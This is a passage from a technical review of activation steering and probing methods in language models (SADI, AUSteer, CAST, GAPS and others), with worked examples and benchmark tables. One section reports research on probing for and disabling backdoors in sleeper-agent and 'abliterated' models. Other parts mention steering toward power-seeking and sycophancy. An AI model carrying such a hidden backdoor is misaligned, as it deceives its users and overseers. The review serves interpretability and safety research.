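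For steering, the comparison reverses, and D works better than w. A step of length 2 along D changes the activation by (1.99, 0.20), which takes an average negative example almost exactly to the average positive one. A step of the same length along w changes it by (0.05, 2.00). The first number barely changes, while the second changes by ten times the gap between the groups, or twenty standard deviations, so the resulting activation is unlike anything in either group.

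Whether this matters depends on the later layers. If they respond mainly to the second number, w might be an efficient steering vector. We can't determine this from the probe's accuracy, because fitting a probe uses only activations and labels, not the text the model writes.

Correlated features cause a related problem, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe for logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. Say that truth moves the activation along (1, 0) and some other feature, such as the topic, moves it along (1, 1). A text with truth t and topic s then has the activation (t + s, s). To recover t, a probe must subtract the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), and it reads truth perfectly. But

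(1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1)

so adding the probe's weights raises truth by two units and also lowers the topic by one. If topics are balanced across the true and false texts, the difference of means is (1, 0) and leaves the topic alone.

### Truth directions in practice

Marks and Tegmark tested this on Llama 2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They chose where to probe and edit by patching, which measures influence directly. They took two prompts that differed in one word, making the final statement true in one and false in the other. They then copied single activations from the true prompt's run into the false prompt's run and recorded how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". Activations around the statement's closing full stop had a large influence, so they trained their probes and made their edits there.

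The directions were built from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means that the direction had no effect, and 1 means that it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap between the two methods may depend on the model.

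Some of the gap in the smaller model could also come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector until adding it raised its own probe's score by the difference in score between an average false statement and an average true one. A step along w raises the logistic probe's score faster than an equal step in any other direction, so the logistic vector can never be longer than the difference of means. In the two-number example, the logistic vector would have a length of 0.25, compared with 2.01 for the difference of means.

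Length can't explain another of their results, which concerns only the difference of means. They built one direction from statements of the form "x is larger than y", and another from those plus "x is smaller than y". Adding the second kind of statement made the direction more accurate as a probe on the Spanish statements, but cut its effect on the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.26. A direction built from likely and unlikely text with no factual content had an effect of 0.70, even though probes trained on that text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some datasets. The true Spanish statements are also likelier text than the false ones, which may partly explain this.

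In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why a model would develop a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false statements next to other false ones, so telling the two apart helps the model predict the tokens that follow. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

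A direction of this sort can still contribute little to a particular answer. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, up from 3–6%, and the truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". But removing the truth directions undid at most 13% of the change in answers. A probe at the position of the answer accounted for at most 18%, although its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94. The models may carry the same information in several places, so that removing one copy leaves the others in use.

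### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Li and colleagues tuned each direction separately, and Marks and Tegmark matched probe scores. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead hold the side effect fixed. They also test a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹D

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. In the two-number example, a λ close to zero gives the discriminant, and the direction turns towards D as λ grows. Setting λ = 2 gives (0.33, 0.10), which lies mostly along the first number. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each direction to unit length and used it both as a probe and as a steering vector. They compared the steering effects at equal KL divergence on neutral sentences.

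In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate. At that setting, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means.

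The choice of direction matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered better than either, with an effect 27% to 56% larger than that of the difference of means. That advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. The order of the two optima was much more stable and held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

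Mathematically, a steering vector is a displacement, whereas a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score. Multiplying every value of the first coordinate by ten would multiply the first entry of D by ten but divide the discriminant's first weight by ten. Sadeghi and Becker therefore need different formulas to transfer the two from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases, though part of the loss may come from the maps.

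### A failure on backdoors and a success on code

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. Anthropic's post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that probes could detect backdoored models. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues also tried to switch the backdoors off in *Ghost Hunt*. They were worried about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the direction for refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and a downloader has no easy way to tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

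Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. That direction worked no better than random ones. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, so activation edits can affect a backdoor, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

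The random directions are an important control, because any large change to the activations may disrupt a backdoor along with everything else. The result covers only one recipe for a probe and fairly small models. It is evidence of a gap between reading and steering only if the six-question direction also detects the backdoors in these 16 models, but Anthropic developed its probe on other models, which it had trained itself.

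In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) did get usable steering vectors from classifiers. At each layer they train a non-linear classifier called a recursive feature machine, and 64 labelled prompts can be enough to train it. For every training example they compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation alters the classifier's output fastest. They combine these gradients into a matrix and take its leading eigenvector, the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive overall. To steer the model, they add each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every token.

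In one test they asked a model to restate a Python program and steered it towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5:

| Source of the vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 4.34 | 4.56 |
| Logistic regression | 3.83 | 4.53 |
| Linear regression | 1.22 | 4.56 |
| Difference of means | 2.61 | 1.38 |
| Principal component | 1.01 | 1.00 |

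The ratings seem sound, since Beaglehole and colleagues ran 15 of the programs with full marks by hand and 14 passed at least five test cases. So the order that Li and colleagues found on TruthfulQA can reverse. This is a little less surprising given Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment results, where the difference of means was also not the best direction in the main test. But linear regression tied for the best score in Gemma and almost completely failed in Llama, so using a classifier doesn't guarantee a good direction either. All five methods translated between human languages about equally well. The code experiment also edits many layers at once and does not equalise side effects, so it is hard to say how much of the reversal is due to the directions themselves.

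### What probe accuracy licenses

If a probe is accurate on new examples, a simple rule can recover the label from the activations at that site, for that kind of text. This may be enough for monitoring. For steering, it makes the site a candidate, which must then be tested by patching or a trial edit to see whether changing the activations there changes the output.

A probe's success at reading a behaviour isn't enough reason to expect that adding its weights to the model's activations will change that behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe direction without checking how well it steers. The check takes little work. One can steer with the probe weights, the difference of means and a few random vectors, each scaled to produce the same level of side effects, and compare what the model writes.

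A direction that detects a behaviour with only mediocre accuracy can still be useful for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single MLP neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but their output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods.

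## How does a mask steer by rescaling chosen components?

The main method that steers with a mask is SADI (semantics-adaptive dynamic intervention), from *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2024). It is a response to the criticism that fixed steering vectors push every input in the same way, regardless of its content.

SADI has three steps:

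1. Compute the difference of means D in every layer from contrast pairs, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one.
2. Build a mask M with a one for the K components that have the largest differences across all layers, and a zero for the rest.
3. While the model runs on a new input, change its activation x to

x' = x + δ(x ⊙ M)

The edit multiplies each selected number by 1 + δ, where δ is the coefficient, and leaves the others unchanged. D is used only to select the numbers, and the signs and sizes of its entries don't affect the multiplier.

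SADI is a little less dynamic than the paper's title suggests. After calibration, M and δ stay fixed, so the same activations are multiplied by the same factor for every input. The input affects only the size and direction of each change, because the change is proportional to the activation itself. SADI also has no gate to switch it off for inputs that don't need steering.

Wang and colleagues built three versions, each with a mask that selects a different kind of component. In the first, a 1 in the mask selects a whole attention head, whose output z is 128 numbers in Llama-2-7B. The edit replaces z with z' = (1 + δ)z, so the head contributes 1 + δ times as much to the residual stream, in the same direction. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) instead adds the same vector whatever the head's output is. The second version selects MLP neurons and so adds more of their fixed output vectors. The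 third selects single coordinates of the hidden states (the residual stream).

### Why the sign matters

The four-number example from the section on contrast pairs shows how this differs from adding a vector. The average difference was D = (0.2, 1.5, −0.1, 0.9), so with K = 2 the mask is M = (0, 1, 0, 1). For the new activation x = (1.0, −0.4, 2.0, 0.5) and δ = 2,

x' = (1.0, −0.4 − 0.8, 2.0, 0.5 + 1.0) = (1.0, −1.2, 2.0, 1.5)

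The multiplication raises x's fourth number from 0.5 to 1.5, a little past the positive examples' average of 1.2. But it lowers the second from −0.4 to −1.2, even though the positive examples average 1.8 there and the negative ones 0.3. No value of δ raises both numbers, since a positive δ lowers the second and a negative δ lowers the fourth. Adding 2D to the same activation raised both.

In general, multiplying moves coordinate i towards the positive examples only if δxᵢ has the same sign as Dᵢ. The total movement along D is

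D·(x' − x) = δ Σ Dᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected coordinates. For x this comes to 2(−0.60 + 0.45) = −0.3, a small step backwards. For the first positive example, (1.0, 2.0, 0.4, 1.0), it is 7.8, and for its negative partner, (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1), it is 1.68. Adding 2D moves all three by the same 6.22. So multiplying pushes hardest on the inputs that already lean towards the behaviour, which are usually the ones that need it least.

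This is still useful for some tasks. Suppose the output of some head points one way when the answer to a question is "yes" and the opposite way when it is "no". Adding a fixed vector would favour the same answer on every question, whereas scaling up the head's output strengthens whichever answer it already supports. Accuracy should improve if the head is usually right but other components outweigh it. A mask suits steering towards correct answers because the correct answer varies from question to question.

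Multiplication can also move a coordinate in the wrong direction when its average is negative for both groups. If it averages −1 on positive examples and −3 on negative ones, D is +2 and the mask may well select it. But δ = 2 then turns −3 into −9, when the coordinate needed to shrink toward −1.

Multiplication also enlarges everything else in a selected coordinate, including the offset that all of a model's activations share. If the offset is much larger than the part that varies between inputs, δxᵢ is nearly the same for every input, so the edit is close to adding a fixed vector that points along the offset instead of along D.

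### SADI on Llama 2

Wang and colleagues compared the three versions with ITI and contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Llama-2-7B-chat. These are the average scores over seven tasks:

| Method | Where it acts | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 64.85 | – |
| ITI | Heads | 67.72 | 2.87 |
| CAA | Residual stream | 68.42 | 3.57 |
| SADI | Heads | 70.08 | 5.23 |
| SADI | Neurons | 67.24 | 2.39 |
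| SADI | Hidden states | 66.14 | 1.29 |

The paper states that all versions of SADI beat ITI and CAA. By its own averages, only the version for heads does.

Comparing methods that act at the same site is more informative. Multiplying scores 2.4 points higher than ITI's added vectors at the attention heads, but 2.3 points lower than CAA's added vector in the residual stream. One possible reason is that the version for heads multiplies a head's whole output, which keeps its direction, while the version for hidden states rescales only a few coordinates, which changes the activation's direction. The table isn't enough to test this explanation, because the methods also differ in how many layers they edit.

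How well the head version works also depends on tuning. Wang and colleagues choose K and δ separately for each task, so a user needs labelled examples for every new task. They report that about 150 contrast pairs are enough to find a good mask, but that figure comes only from COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. SADI also lowered some scores on Mistral, another model. They used all 817 TruthfulQA questions both to find the mask and to test it, so that result is weak evidence of how well the mask would work on new questions.

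### What the ablations support

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Wang and colleagues ran their ablations on StoryCloze, where the model chooses the right ending for a short story. The full method scored 79.75. The score fell to 71.87 with a random mask in place of the chosen one, and to 69.42 with the chosen mask but a fixed vector in place of the input's own activation.

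The tests of ITI lacked a control like the random mask. The gap of almost 8 points suggests that large average differences indicate which components are useful, at least on this task.

The 10-point drop with a fixed vector probably comes partly from a badly chosen δ, not only from making the change independent of the input. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they retuned δ after the replacement, and the right δ would almost certainly be different. In the four-number example, the selected part of x has length 0.64 and the selected part of D has length 1.75, so the same δ would produce an edit nearly three times as large. CAA, which also adds a fixed vector, scored 74.65 on StoryCloze, so a fixed vector can do at least 5 points better than the ablation suggests.

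### An outside test

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares its own method with several baselines, including SADI, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored written answers from 1 to 4 for behaviours such as power-seeking and corrigibility. The TruthfulQA column combines truthfulness and informativeness. The last two columns give accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and school mathematics (GSM8K) with steering on.

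| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| ITI | 2.59 | 2.60 | 66.8 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 2.79 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| SADI | 2.58 | 2.49 | 75.9 | 48.8 | 58.6 |

SADI steered about as strongly as the other two, apart from a weaker effect on corrigibility, and did far less damage. Accuracy on mathematics fell by about 17 points with SADI and by 61 with CAA.

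These losses are probably larger than a careful user would see, because Luo and colleagues chose each coefficient for the strongest steering, without regard to the other tasks, and applied ITI at every head instead of a selected few. Their comparison is still better evidence for SADI than the SADI paper provides, since nobody involved had a reason to favour the method.

The result is also slightly surprising. Power-seeking has a fixed direction and the researcher wants more of it on every input, so one would expect adding a vector to work clearly better than multiplying. The shared offset may explain why it didn't. If a head's output is much the same on most inputs, scaling it up is much like adding a constant vector, and calibration may have found heads where that vector happens to favour the behaviour. Nobody appears to have checked this, but a simple test would be to compare SADI with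 a version that uses each head's average output in place of its current one.

### Selecting without multiplying, and multiplying around the mean

SADI combines two choices that don't have to go together: changing only a few numbers, and changing them by multiplication. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, keep the first and drop the second. Their edit is

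x' = x + α(m ⊙ v)

where v is a steering vector, m is a mask over its coordinates and α is the coefficient. They train v and m together. In the four-number example, with v = D, α = 2 and the same mask as before, the result is (1.0, 2.6, 2.0, 2.3). Both selected numbers now move towards the positive examples, and the other two stay where they were.

Masked vectors using 10% to 30% of the coordinates came close to a full vector trained in the same way, scoring 2.86 to 2.87 against 2.94 for power-seeking and 3.96 against 3.98 for wealth-seeking. Doan and colleagues summarise this as 97% to 100% of the full vector's effectiveness, but those percentages somewhat overstate the mask's relative effect because they compare final scores rather than gains over the unsteered model. When the researchers subtracted the vectors to suppress wealth-seeking, the masked versions worked better, lowering the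 score to 1.12 to 1.14, against 1.40 for the full vector. The full vector was slightly better at blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. At a coefficient of 2, it stopped every attack, while the masked version let a few through.

The other option is to keep the multiplication but measure from a better starting point than zero. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) describes a method of this kind, Diagonal ACT, and uses it on language models that fill in text in any order instead of from left to right. For each coordinate it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ on the source examples (here the negative ones) and on the target examples (the positive ones). It then maps the activation to

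T(x) = μ_target + (σ_target / σ_source) ⊙ (x − μ_source)

The map measures how far x lies from the source mean, stretches that distance by the ratio of the two spreads, and sets it down from the target mean. A coefficient β decides how much of the way to go:

x' = x + β(T(x) − x)

In the four-number example, the negative examples average (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the positive ones (0.8, 1.8, 0.3, 1.2). The two sets have equal spreads in every number except the first, where the positive spread is twice as large. With β = 1, the activation x = (1.0, −0.4, 2.0, 0.5) becomes (1.6, 1.1, 1.9, 1.4). The second number rises from −0.4 to 1.1, whereas SADI lowered it to −1.2.

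Wherever the two groups have equal spreads, T(x) − x is the difference of their means, so Diagonal ACT includes adding a vector as a special case. It multiplies only to the extent that one group varies more than the other. SADI instead multiplies by a fixed factor that doesn't depend on the groups' spreads.

### AUSteer: a separate factor for each coordinate

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that a whole head is too large a unit to edit. Their method, AUSteer, works on single coordinates. The argument starts from the way a weight matrix W uses an activation:

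Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

In the sum, each coordinate xᵢ multiplies one fixed column wᵢ. Feng and colleagues call such a column an atomic unit. Different columns promote different output tokens, so multiplying a whole head by one factor strengthens useful and harmful columns together.

They illustrated this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by editing one head in layer 27 of Llama-2-7B-chat. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 71.56% with ITI and 73.70% with SADI. They then edited the head's coordinates one at a time, trying every fourth one. Some lowered accuracy, and the best, number 84, raised it to 74.53%. Editing four good coordinates together raised accuracy further, and adding two bad ones lowered it.

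The spread between coordinates supports this well. The 74.53% figure is weaker evidence, because picking the best of 32 attempts favours lucky ones. Feng and colleagues also show that coordinate 84 makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely on a question whose answer is "yes". We can't tell from that example whether the coordinate favours correct answers or just "yes".

AUSteer chooses coordinates by counting how often the positive and negative examples differ in the same direction. For each coordinate, r⁺ is the share of contrast pairs in which the positive example has the higher value, and r⁻ is the share in which it has the lower one. The score is the larger of the two. A coordinate that is higher on the positive side in 90% of pairs scores 0.9, however small the differences are. AUSteer ignores size because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so ranking by average difference,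 as SADI does, favours late layers. The drawback is that tiny but consistent differences count as much as large ones. In the four-number example, all four coordinates score 1, including the third, where the groups differ by only 0.1.

AUSteer then multiplies each selected coordinate by its own factor:

x'ᵢ = (1 + γᵢ)xᵢ

with γᵢ = αr⁺ if r⁺ is the larger share and γᵢ = −αr⁻ otherwise. The coefficient α is common to all coordinates. Like SADI's mask, these factors stay fixed after calibration.

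This scaling flips the sign of an activation when γᵢ is below −1, although Feng and colleagues write that it preserves the sign. The best values of α in their experiments ran from 8 to 100. With α = 8 and r⁻ = 1, the factor is 1 − 8 = −7, so the third number in the example would go from 2.0 to −14, even though it averages 0.3 in the positive examples and 0.4 in the negative ones. AUSteer therefore changes the sign of a coordinate that tends to be lower on positive examples and makes it several times larger in magnitude, instead of shrinking it. A coordinate with a high r⁺ has the same problem as in SADI, because a large positive factor makes a negative value more negative.

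### Does the finer selection pay off?

Changing only a few coordinates seems to work well on the benchmarks. Feng and colleagues tested two versions, one for attention heads and one for feed-forward blocks, and let each change at most 100 coordinates. SADI changes 128 or 256 coordinates in every head it selects, depending on the model, and CAA changes all 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of common-sense questions and two sets of mathematical word problems.

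| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.01 | 78.21 | 78.64 |
| ITI | 58.97 | 81.17 | 80.16 |
| CAA | 58.47 | 81.11 | 80.63 |
| SADI (heads) | 59.49 | 82.05 | 80.80 |
| AUSteer (heads) | 59.64 | 82.83 | 83.21 |
| AUSteer (feed-forward) | 61.34 | 83.96 | 81.50 |

Both versions beat SADI on average in all three models, but the better version changes from model to model, so a user would have to find out which one to use. SADI's average lead over ITI and CAA is under a point in each model, smaller than in its original paper. SADI also trails on some individual tasks, such as BoolQ with Llama 2, where it scored 74.35% and CAA scored 74.98%.

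AUSteer also did well on written answers. On Llama 2, it scored 89.24 for detoxification in the feed-forward version, compared with SADI's 86.32. On prompts about general helpfulness, it improved the win rate over unsteered answers by 22 points, compared with 13.5 for SADI. Three human annotators saw a much smaller difference, giving AUSteer an average quality rating of 3.4 out of 5 and SADI 3.3.

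Like SADI, AUSteer needs tuning for each task, and the best number of coordinates ranged from 2 to 100. When Feng and colleagues chose the settings on only 100 validation examples, the Llama 2 average fell from 61.34 to 61.03, still above SADI's 59.49. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on an exhaustive search.

Their ablations on Gemma help separate the effect of selection from that of multiplication:

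- Random coordinates gave 79.08, less than a point above no steering.
- Choosing coordinates by average difference, as SADI does, gave 83.12.
- Using the same factor for every selected coordinate gave 83.04.
- Adding the average difference instead of multiplying gave 82.05.

The full method scored 83.96. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding irrelevant coordinates, and the new scoring rule improves on SADI's simpler one by less than a point. The 1.91-point gap between multiplying and adding is more interesting. Both edits use AUSteer's selection, so this comparison is better controlled than the one on StoryCloze, but it is fair only if the added vector also had its best coefficient.

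Editing more coordinates reduced the gain from steering. On COPA, Llama 2 scored 70.8% without steering, 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates edited, 77.2% with 200 and 73.2% with 500. With 1,000 or more, accuracy stayed between 70.4% and 70.8%, no better than without steering. Feng and colleagues conclude that the extra coordinates add noise, but strong noise should push accuracy well below the baseline. For the largest edits, tuning may instead have produced a coefficient too small to have any effect.

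They also tried the reverse, shrinking the coordinates with the lowest scores. This raised accuracy from 70.52% to 73.36% on BoolQ and from 50.91% to 53.12% on WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to. AUSteer, which turns up the relevant coordinates, reached 75.57% and 53.28%, so shrinking achieved more than half of AUSteer's gain on both tasks. Shrinking was clearly worse on COPA, at 71.6% against 82.8%.

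The gains are smaller in larger models, partly because there is less room to improve. AUSteer raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 89.54% to 90.67% on BoolQ, from 98.6% to 99.2% on COPA and from 78.14% to 79.95% on WinoGrande.

### The scaling form fails on music

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, tried AUSteer on a model that generates music by removing noise step by step. They wanted to add or remove features such as a piano or a female voice without changing the rest of the track. AUSteer's multiplication gave essentially no gain, so they kept its selected coordinates, used the signed scores as a sparse vector, and added that vector to the activations. Their main measure is higher when the concept becomes stronger for the same amount of change to the audio. Switching from multiplication to addition raised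 it from −0.008 to 0.219 for vocal style and from 0.028 to 0.087 for the singer's gender.

Staniszewski and colleagues don't explain the failure, but multiplication may be poorly suited to the task. A mask has very little piano to amplify in a track without one, whereas the text of a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer. The transfer also changed the type of model and the editing site, so it doesn't prove that multiplication fails whenever a concept is absent.

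By copying activations between runs, Staniszewski and colleagues found that two layers of the music model control most concepts. For the piano, only 2.4% of the coordinates that AUSteer selected by counting signs were in those two layers. Restricting the selection to those layers roughly doubled the effect, from 0.049 to 0.102. The restriction didn't help for every concept, but it improved the average. This suggests that counting signs, like probing, finds places where a concept is easy to read and can miss places where changing the activations alters the music.

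## How can steering act only when the input calls for it?

A fixed steering vector pushes every input, whether or not the input needs it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small Qwen model with an added refusal vector declined to write a story romanticising suicide, but also declined to name two countries that use the euro. A constant push can also backfire on inputs that already show the wanted behaviour, as it did in Im and Li's multiple-choice tests. SADI's multiplication adapts the size of the push to the input, but has no mechanism for turning it off.

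The methods in this section let the input decide whether to push, how hard to push, or in which direction.

### A condition that switches the vector on

Lee and colleagues call their method conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses an ordinary steering vector v and a second vector q, the condition vector, which stands for a type of input such as harmful requests:

x' = x + g(x)·c·v

g(x) = 1 if |cos(x, q)| > t, and 0 otherwise

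The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, and t is a threshold. For x = (3, 4) and q = (1, 0), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 switches the steering vector on. The activation (−3, 4) switches it on too, because the formula doesn't depend on the sign of x's component along q. In practice, Lee and colleagues squash the entries of x's projection onto q before they compare it with x.

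The gate needs its own data. For harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched them with harmless instructions from a public dataset. The condition vector is the first principal component of the activations on both sets. A search then picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 falls below 0.048. Harmful prompts therefore align less with the "harmful" vector than harmless ones do, but the gate still works because the vector only has to separate the two groups.

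They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

This is a large improvement on refusing everything, but the test is rather easy. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so the gate could partly be detecting differences in style. It would be harder to separate a request for a poison recipe from a parent's question about which household products are poisonous.

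Lee and colleagues controlled for style better in a second experiment. They rewrote the same 1,300 harmless prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or crime, and built a condition vector for each category. They could combine conditions with "or", or reverse one so that the model refused everything outside its category. Reversing worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories.

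Once the gate opens, it stays open for the rest of the generation, so a user can lose the whole answer to a false alarm. If the gate misses a harmful prompt, no steering is applied.

### Gating single coordinates

CAST adds the full vector whenever its gate is open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a decision for every coordinate of the residual stream:

x' = x + c·g(x)·(s ⊙ p(x)) ⊙ v

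Here g is a gate for the whole token, from CAST or from DSAS, a method that uses a probe's output as a soft gate. The lists s and p(x) contain ones and zeros. The list s is fixed in advance and keeps the coordinates whose values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted text. For each coordinate, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A probability of 0.5 means the coordinate carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep the coordinates whose probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

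The second list changes at every token. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to a coordinate's values on unwanted text and another to its values on wanted text. They steer the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted text.

In the four-number example from earlier sections, the negative examples average (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the positive ones (0.8, 1.8, 0.3, 1.2). Suppose s keeps the second and fourth numbers. For x = (1.0, −0.4, 2.0, 0.5), both of those numbers are closer to the negative averages than to the positive ones, so GAPS steers both, and with c = g = 1 the result is (1.0, 1.1, 2.0, 1.4). For the positive example (1.0, 2.0, 0.4, 1.0), GAPS steers neither, whereas the constant vector would have raised the second number from 2.0 to 3.5.

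Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. The table shows the lowest percentage of toxic continuations each version reached while staying within two limits on side effects. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of correct answers on a knowledge test could fall by at most 3%.

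| Gates | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| DSAS alone | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with s | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS with p(x) | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Most of the benefit comes from the gate that responds to the current activation, which beat the fixed selection in seven of eight combinations of model, task and token gate. The fixed selection is less dependable, since adding it to p(x) made the Qwen result worse. Fereidouni and colleagues seem to have chosen each steering strength using the same results they report, so the 0.48% may slightly overstate how well the method works.

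They also tried a simpler gate that steers a coordinate whenever its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for unwanted text. It did worse than p(x) in all eight combinations. They attribute this to the overlap between the two groups, where the simpler gate steers values that fit wanted text just as well. It can also miss extreme values. In the example, −0.4 is 3.5 standard deviations below the average for unwanted text, so the simpler gate would leave it alone, although it is the value that should be raised most.

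GAPS needs no training beyond what the token gate requires, but its decisions on individual coordinates can be unreliable. If the two bell curves have equal spreads, a coordinate that barely passes the 0.61 cut-off falls on the correct side only about 58% of the time. The method presumably works because the errors partly average out over many coordinates and the token gate removes many harmless cases first.

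The formula for p(x) also assumes that unwanted text is as common as wanted text. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed share of unwanted text where most text is harmless. This could effectively stop GAPS from steering weak coordinates. If the assumed share were 1%, a coordinate near the cut-off would have to lie more than 11 standard deviations beyond the midpoint before GAPS steered it.

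A gate that steers fewer tokens tends to do less damage, even if it chooses them badly. The random gate in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers each token with a fixed probability p, is therefore a useful control. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) includes such a gate in a comparison where every gate uses the same direction, layer and strength. An informed gate should beat a random one that steers equally often, but GAPS's main ablation doesn't include a random mask.

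### A strength learned from prompting

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measure how a prompt changes a model's activations. For example, they prompt a model to be sycophantic and save its response. They then run that response through the model twice, once after the sycophancy prompt and once after the plain prompt. The difference between the two runs' activations at each token is the effect of the sycophancy prompt.

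In Llama-3.2-3B this push was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. A constant vector can't reproduce that pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement, or PSR, keeps a single direction z but computes a strength for every token:

x' = x + α·ReLU(w·x + b)·z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the activation (3, 4) gets a strength of 3 − 1 = 2, while (0.5, 4) gets zero because 0.5 − 1 is negative. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the activation itself can predict the strength, because a response token receives information from the steering prompt only through attention, and attention also uses dot products with the current activation to set how much the token receives.

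PSR needs more preparation than a difference of means. The researcher collects pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, generates responses to the prompts that include it, and can use a language model to discard responses that are incoherent or don't show the behaviour. Gradient descent then fits w, b and z, either to match the activations produced with the instruction or to make the generated responses likely. The second objective can work better when the instruction's effect doesn't lie along one direction. PSR can edit a single layer or all of them.

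The gate can close permanently. If w·x + b is negative on every token, ReLU outputs zero everywhere and passes back no gradient to correct the weights. To prevent this, Heyman and Vandeputte add a penalty whenever the strengths over a response sum to less than 1. ReLU also has no upper limit, so an unusual activation with a large w·x would receive a very large push. From the training responses, the gate can learn *where in a response* to push, but it doesn't obviously learn which requests to leave alone. CAST's condition is meant for that.

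### When a weight edit is gated steering

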